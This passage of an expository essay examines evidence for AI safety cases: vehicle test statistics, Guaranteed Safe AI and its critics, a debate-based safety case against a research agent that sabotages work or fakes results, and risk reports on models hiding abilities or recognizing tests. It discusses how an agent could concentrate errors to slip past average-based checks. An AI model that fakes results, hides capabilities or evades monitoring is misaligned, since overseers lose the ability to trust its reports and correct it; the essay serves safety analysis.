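| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
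| Steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passes every general test, so the safety case would have looked complete without the targeted trials. In those trials, the vehicle starts near the obstacle and misses two requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to stage 3.

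Even a pass could come from a vehicle whose true success rate is below 60%. If the true rate were 59%, 1,000 trials would still show 60.2% or more nearly one time in four. A vehicle with a true success rate of 61% would need about 6,500 trials to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is above 60%.

The second requirement applies to each mission, but the test result is an average. A quarter of the missions could spend 60 steps in unsafe zones and the rest about one, and the average would still be 15.9. The reward also allows a trade-off between collisions and steps in unsafe zones that the requirements don't, because it penalizes one collision as much as 100 of those steps.

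Model checking adds nothing beyond more trials when the question is how likely the system is to succeed. Its calculation is exact and correct, but the verification team estimated the model's transition probabilities from 5,000 further trials. Each state in the model records the remaining energy, which falls by one unit per step and so acts as a clock. If the model keeps every energy level separate, it reproduces the share of trials in each state at each step, so the computed chance of success equals the share of the 5,000 trials that succeeded.

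The codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are also mistakenly swapped in the printed formulas, so the formal requirement is for a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results are reported correctly. A model checker would have verified the printed formula as readily as the intended one, so someone has to compare the formal requirement with the one in ordinary language.

### The case for guarantees

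Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. Testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that the deployed system will meet similar situations. The paper's example is a car that drives a million miles without trouble. It probably fails less than once in a million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Even if other drivers don't change, the clean record doesn't prove that failure rate, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one.

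They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The analogy supports using theory, but not necessarily proofs, because bridge engineers work with tolerances and estimated loads.

Their alternative has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. A shield for the track robot is a small example, with position and speed as the world model and "never leave the track" as the specification.

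The certificate can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In harder cases, it can be an estimate of such a limit that converges to a correct value with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. If feasible, the model should do this by allowing for more than could really happen. The coverage requirement has attracted most of the criticism.

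### Dickson's objections and the replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers a critique by Andrew Dickson, who objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The verification ruled out certain errors in the program but didn't prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. Dickson adds that a physical model needs detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are often unavailable, and that any guarantee would cover only short periods. He also thinks supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI expect to prove failure rates of zero.

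The last objection is the easiest to answer. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

The main reply to the others is that a model can be true without being exact. Engineers who can't predict a temperature may still be able to prove that it stays below 50 degrees. A model that includes everything the real system could do, and perhaps more, is a *sound overapproximation*, and any safety property proved for the model also holds for the real system. Such a model doesn't need exact starting conditions. A monitor can compare the running system with the model and hand control to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. With a backup, short guarantees are also useful, because the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next few steps.

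This works for the track robot. "The robot never moves more than three positions in one step" is true however often the motors stall, and it is enough for a shield. However, a shield permits fewer actions when its model allows for more possibilities. In the extreme case, a model in which anything can happen is sound, but no action is safe in it.

A guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and a monitor looks for signs that it isn't. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore seems mistaken in arguing that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee were real. The critic also called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and this objection is harder to dismiss. In another forum's discussion of the same work, a critic asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a verifier would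 need to prove that a chatbot can't manipulate its users.

The reply offers a table-tennis robot as encouragement. Its designers modelled the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs, and the model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the model has no certified limit on its error, so a proof based on it would not guarantee how the robot behaves, and the example doesn't settle the question. The approach is most convincing where engineers can name physical limits that always hold, and least convincing where harm depends on how people respond.

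### A safety case that relies on learning theory

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case for a future AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent would be somewhat better than humans at the work, so its overseers couldn't simply check its answers. The safety case has to show that the agent won't sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. This was the first safety case sketch to use theory about training as its central evidence.

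The training method is *debate*, in which one copy of the model argues for an answer, another challenges it, and a simulated human judge decides the outcome. Debate is meant to make honesty the best strategy for both copies. The safety case rests on four claims: that training has brought both copies close to their best strategies, that copies playing those strategies are usually right, that continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment, and that the agent can't cause a disaster with so few errors.

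A known weakness of debate is the *obfuscated argument*. A dishonest debater breaks a question into many smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can feasibly compute which one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the second debater assigns probabilities to the smaller claims instead of having to find the false one. If one of 100 claims is false and nobody can tell which, giving each a probability of 99% is reasonable, and the first debater can't exploit the error without knowing where it is. The proof uses a formal version of this idea, in which the debaters can't computationally distinguish the estimates from the truth.

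The table shows what Buhl and colleagues offer for the main premises.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Suitable strategies exist for debaters with limited computing power | A proof |
| Ordinary training can find them | A theorem about games small enough for a table, which debate is not |
| Training has settled down | Observation of diminishing improvement |
| The model hasn't avoided strategies that it doesn't want training to reinforce | Methods that don't exist yet |
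| Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of every argument | A proof |
| Small errors in the probabilities don't change the result | Left blank |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates |
| The simulated judge imitates them faithfully | Tests of the judge's ability to deceive |
| Sabotage would take many bad actions | Expert analysis of possible attacks |

Only two of these premises would have a proof that applies directly, and neither concerns the trained agent. One proof shows that good strategies exist, and the other connects the debate to a calculation far too large to run. The proofs don't show that the calculation yields true answers. Some truths may depend on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. A false answer might also win if a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches, so that every branch looks sound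 on its own.

The problem in the second row also appeared in earlier sections. Theorists can solve a game of this kind in linear time if they list all the strategies in a table. That isn't possible with a large neural network, so the theorem covers a different formalization of the same game. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak.

#### What counts as one action

The error rate also depends on the formalization. With perfect feedback, the agent's total loss compared with an honest agent would be of order ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, and k is the delay before the next round of training. If debate leaves an error rate of ε′, this adds a second term, ρε′T. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 and 100 after 10,000 decisions, and they are equal after a million. After that the second term is larger, and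 the average loss per decision levels off at about 0.01 instead of falling to zero.

Suppose the agent issues 10,000 commands in one run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad commands. The expected number of bad commands is 10. If the errors are independent, the probability of 50 or more is below 10⁻¹⁸. If the agent can concentrate its errors in certain runs, the probability could be as high as 20% without changing the average. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, so the 20% figure is the relevant one.

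Now suppose the developers treat each task of 100 commands as one action, so the run has 100 actions. The share of bad actions could range from 0.1%, if all the commands in a bad task are bad, to 10%, if the bad commands fall in separate tasks. One bad task could contain all 50 commands needed for sabotage. A developer who kept the old figures of 0.1% and 50 would expect 0.1 bad actions when sabotage required 50, and would wrongly conclude that the run was safe. Buhl and colleagues list "what counts as an 'action'" among their open questions.

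They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. For now, it is useful for showing which results are missing. A safety case that states where evidence is missing is more informative than one that cites a theorem about something else in its place.

### What claims about current models rest on

Companies that already deploy powerful models can't wait for these results. The AI company Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of catastrophic risk from its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger that the models might pursue harmful goals. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Others are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

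The support comes from tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and monitoring. None of the eight claims is a theorem about learning. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing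 from it.

Arguments that rely on a model's limited capability weaken as models improve. Buhl and colleagues describe an expected progression in which developers first argue that a model can't do serious harm, then that safeguards would stop it, and finally that it wouldn't try. The debate sketch addresses the final stage, where the theory is least complete.

Assessing the evidence on automated research and development also requires judgment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October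 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can't check these conclusions the way they can check a published proof.

### Rewriting a claim about the track robot

Suppose the robot's engineers write the following in their safety case:

> The robot uses a learning algorithm with proven sublinear regret. It will therefore perform close to optimally and is safe to use in the workshop.

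This names no environment, competitor, unit or amount of data. To supply them, suppose the robot works in episodes of 100 one-second steps, and the best policy delivers a part every 20 steps, or five per episode. The standard regret bound for single actions is of order H√(SAHK) over K episodes. With 100 states, 16 actions and H = 100, this is 40,000√K parts, if we take the constant as 1 and ignore logarithms and start-up terms. The average shortfall per episode is then 40,000/√K. A more careful claim would be:

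> This claim rests on three assumptions: the robot's position and gripper, together with its action, determine the probabilities of what happens next; these probabilities stay the same between episodes; and someone puts the robot back on the track before each episode. If they hold, then with 95% probability over training, the robot's average shortfall relative to the best policy that chooses among the 16 joint actions using the state and the step number is at most about one part per episode over the first 1.6 billion episodes. We tested the first two assumptions on logged data and check the third with a written record of every reset. The claim does not cover falls or injuries.

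This is a much weaker claim, and it is useless for a physical robot, which would take about 5,000 years to complete 1.6 billion episodes. After one year of continuous running, the bound allows an average shortfall of 71 parts per episode, although the robot can deliver at most five. The bound first drops below five after about 200 years.

A simulator that runs a million steps per second could finish in two days. But the claim would then be about the simulator, so the safety case would also need evidence that the simulator resembles the workshop.

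### Three changes to the same claim

The engineers can now test how much of the claim depends on their choices.

| Change | Bound over K episodes | Episodes for an average shortfall of one part | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000√K | 1.6 × 10⁹ | |
| Four on-off choices replace each joint action | 438,000√K | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | It survives with a larger number |
| Positions a hundred times finer | 400,000√K | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | It survives with a larger number |
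| The state leaves out the gripper | 28,000√K | 8 × 10⁸ | It fails |
| Each fall costs 100 parts | 4,040,000√K | 1.6 × 10¹³ | It becomes a different claim |

Coding each action as four bits makes an episode 400 steps long, and the formula then requires 120 times as many episodes. This coding, called serialization, is an equivalent reformulation, so the claim about performance still holds. The safety case also has to specify whether the learner knows the code, because a learner that knows it needs no more episodes than before.

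Leaving out the gripper is the only change that reduces the number of episodes, and it halves it. But the problem is then no longer an MDP, so the theorem doesn't apply. The comparison class is also weaker, because its controllers see only the position and the step number. They could use the step number to follow a timetable, but a single stalled motor would put them off schedule.

The harm count causes the most serious failure, because regret is measured in parts. A robot that drives off the end of the track after its last delivery loses no parts, and someone puts it back before the next episode, so it could fall in every episode with zero regret. The theorem therefore never supported the original claim that the robot is safe.

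The engineers could subtract 100 parts from the reward for each fall. If the best policy never falls and no other policy delivers more parts, an average shortfall of one part then allows at most one fall per 100 episodes. But the rewards would range from −100 to 1, which raises the required number of episodes about 10,000-fold. The limit is also an average over training, so most of the falls could come early.

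A workable safety case for this robot would use different evidence for each claim. A shield with a tested model of position and speed can support the claim about falls. For deliveries, the engineers can stop the learning and run the final policy for 1,000 episodes, which takes 28 hours. Since each episode delivers between zero and five parts, this estimates the policy's average to within about 0.2 parts with 95% confidence. The test doesn't measure how much better another policy might be. The regret theorem addresses only that gap, which has little to do with safety in this workshop.

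### What the dependence discredits

Recoding the robot's actions didn't make it harder to control, so the 120-fold increase doesn't mean the task got harder. A bound is poor evidence that one real task is harder or safer than another, unless both are formalized in comparable ways. For the same reason, words such as "sublinear", "polynomial" and "near-optimal" are poor evidence on their own.

The theorem remains true, and it can still show that one algorithm needs less data than another under the same formalization. An engineer who rejected every result that depends on how the problem is set up would have to reject tests as well. The delivery vehicle's success rate fell from 60.8% to 57.6% when the testers changed where it started, and its time in unsafe zones was acceptable only as an average.

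The following steps apply to any learning guarantee in a safety case:

1. Write down what counts as a state, an action, a time step, a reward and an episode, and who resets the system.
2. List the assumptions about the environment, and mark each as proved, tested or accepted.
3. Describe the best policy in the comparison class and what it would achieve in physical units.
4. Check whether good results can offset bad ones, within a run or between runs.
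5. Put the system's own numbers into the bound, with its constants, and convert the data into hours of operation. Discard the bound if it is weaker than an obvious limit.
6. Recode the actions, change the state map and count harm differently. Record which parts of the claim change.
7. Confirm that the guarantee covers the policy that will be deployed, not only the average over training.
8. Decide which observations would invalidate the claim, who will look for them and what the system will do then.

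A checklist can also make a system safe only on paper. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore phrase theirs as questions and require evidence or a written justification for each answer. Three people who work on drones and ground vehicles tried it. When asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, one participant had no complete answer. The participant reasoned that the drone could at least detect problems "assuming we do have some sort of anomaly detection already onboard", and the published table shows a tick beside that answer.
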